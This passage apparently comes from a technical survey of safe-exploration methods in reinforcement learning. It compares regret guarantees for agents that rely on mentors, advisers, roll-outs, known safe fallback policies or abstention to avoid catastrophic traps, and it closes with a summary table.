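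Kosoy measures discounted regret from the starting state and lets γ approach 1. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1-γ), the regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring all other factors, H = 10⁸ gives a regret of a million units of reward, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations.

Those factors can be large. The bound grows roughly as N^1.5 with the number of hypotheses N. With 100 hypotheses it is a thousand times larger, so it exceeds the maximum possible regret at H = 10⁸ and is uninformative until H passes about 10¹². The theorem also covers only finitely many states and actions, and it requires choosing the algorithm's settings for a particular γ in advance.

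In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) replace the adviser's judgement with a demonstration. The learner names a policy and receives a sample of what would happen if someone followed it. At the two doors, one short roll-out through the left door is enough for the agent to learn which door to take while it stays outside. Maillard and colleagues report what they call active regret of order √T in a large class of multichain environments, with only about log T steps of roll-outs. Plaut and colleagues add that the method relies on a finite state space and that the bound includes a quantity specific to each environment. Someone must also be able to produce the roll-outs, using a simulator or a disposable copy of the environment.

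Cohen and colleagues follow their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In any computable environment, Mentee's value is at least that of the mentor's policy in the long run. This guarantee holds if the agent's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and the effective horizon stays bounded.

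The test environment for Mentee was a 10×10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of -30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward, on average over 20 simulations, than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

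However, Mentee's theorem compares values from the agent's current history, so, like average loss, it does not measure what the agent lost by entering a trap. An agent in a trap does as well as the mentor would in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. The grid results are encouraging about Mentee's behaviour, but the theorem still does not bound regret.

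### Safety knowledge and the option to do nothing

Another approach is to give the agent safety knowledge before the run starts. In the simplest version, someone has to write a complete list of catastrophic actions, which the agent then never takes. The agent can learn about everything else as if there were no traps.

A weaker form of prior knowledge is a known safe policy that the agent can always fall back on. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) points out that much of this work also assumes that the harm from any one step is limited and that the fallback policy stays within the permitted level of harm by a known margin. Suppose the agent may cause an expected harm of 0.05 per step, the fallback causes 0.03, and no action causes more than 1. The agent can then take an arbitrary action on about 2% of steps and use the fallback on the rest without exceeding the permitted level.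 If the fallback caused 0.049, that share would shrink to about 0.1%, and if a single action could do unlimited harm, no share above zero would be guaranteed to keep the agent within the permitted level.

Liaw and Plaut study that last case without a mentor. On each round, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing means following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works at one familiar point, x = 0, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and the agent learns nothing from abstaining.

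The negative results show why such an agent must be cautious and why caution may not be enough. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from 0 is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function. A standard algorithm that begins by trying every action once would commit in the first round.

On the other hand, suppose every situation is at distance T from the familiar point. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing might gain 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that commits even once risks losing 999, and one that never commits may miss a total gain of 1,000. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case, which is the two-door problem with the added option of staying outside.

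For any fixed distribution of situations, they prove that a cautious algorithm has sublinear expected regret. The algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar point, using a larger region for longer runs, and abstains outside it. Inside the region, it commits unless its data already show that committing would be harmful. As with the mentor, the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

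The model has no states for the agent to change. A disastrous commitment causes a large immediate loss but doesn't affect which situations come next, so the theorem covers large losses but not traps. The agent must also be able to abstain safely. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but stopping halfway through one may kill the patient.

| Source of information | What it must provide | Other main assumptions | Guarantee |
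|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | The action it would take, on request | Local generalisation, perfect distances, a learnable class of policies | Sublinear regret against the mentor |
| Adviser (Kosoy) | Only safe actions, and sometimes an optimal one | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses | Sublinear regret against an optimal policy, as γ approaches 1 |
| Roll-outs (Maillard and colleagues) | Samples of what a chosen policy would do | Finitely many states, a restricted class of multichain environments | Active regret of order √T |
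| Mentor (Cohen and colleagues) | Actions during exploration | A prior that includes the truth, a bounded horizon | At least the mentor's value from the current history, in the long run |
| Known safe policy | A fallback with a known safety margin | Limited harm per step | Low regret within the safety limit |
| Abstention (Liaw and Plaut) | A harmless way to do nothing, and one point where acting is good | Gradually changing rewards, independent situations, no states | Sublinear regret |
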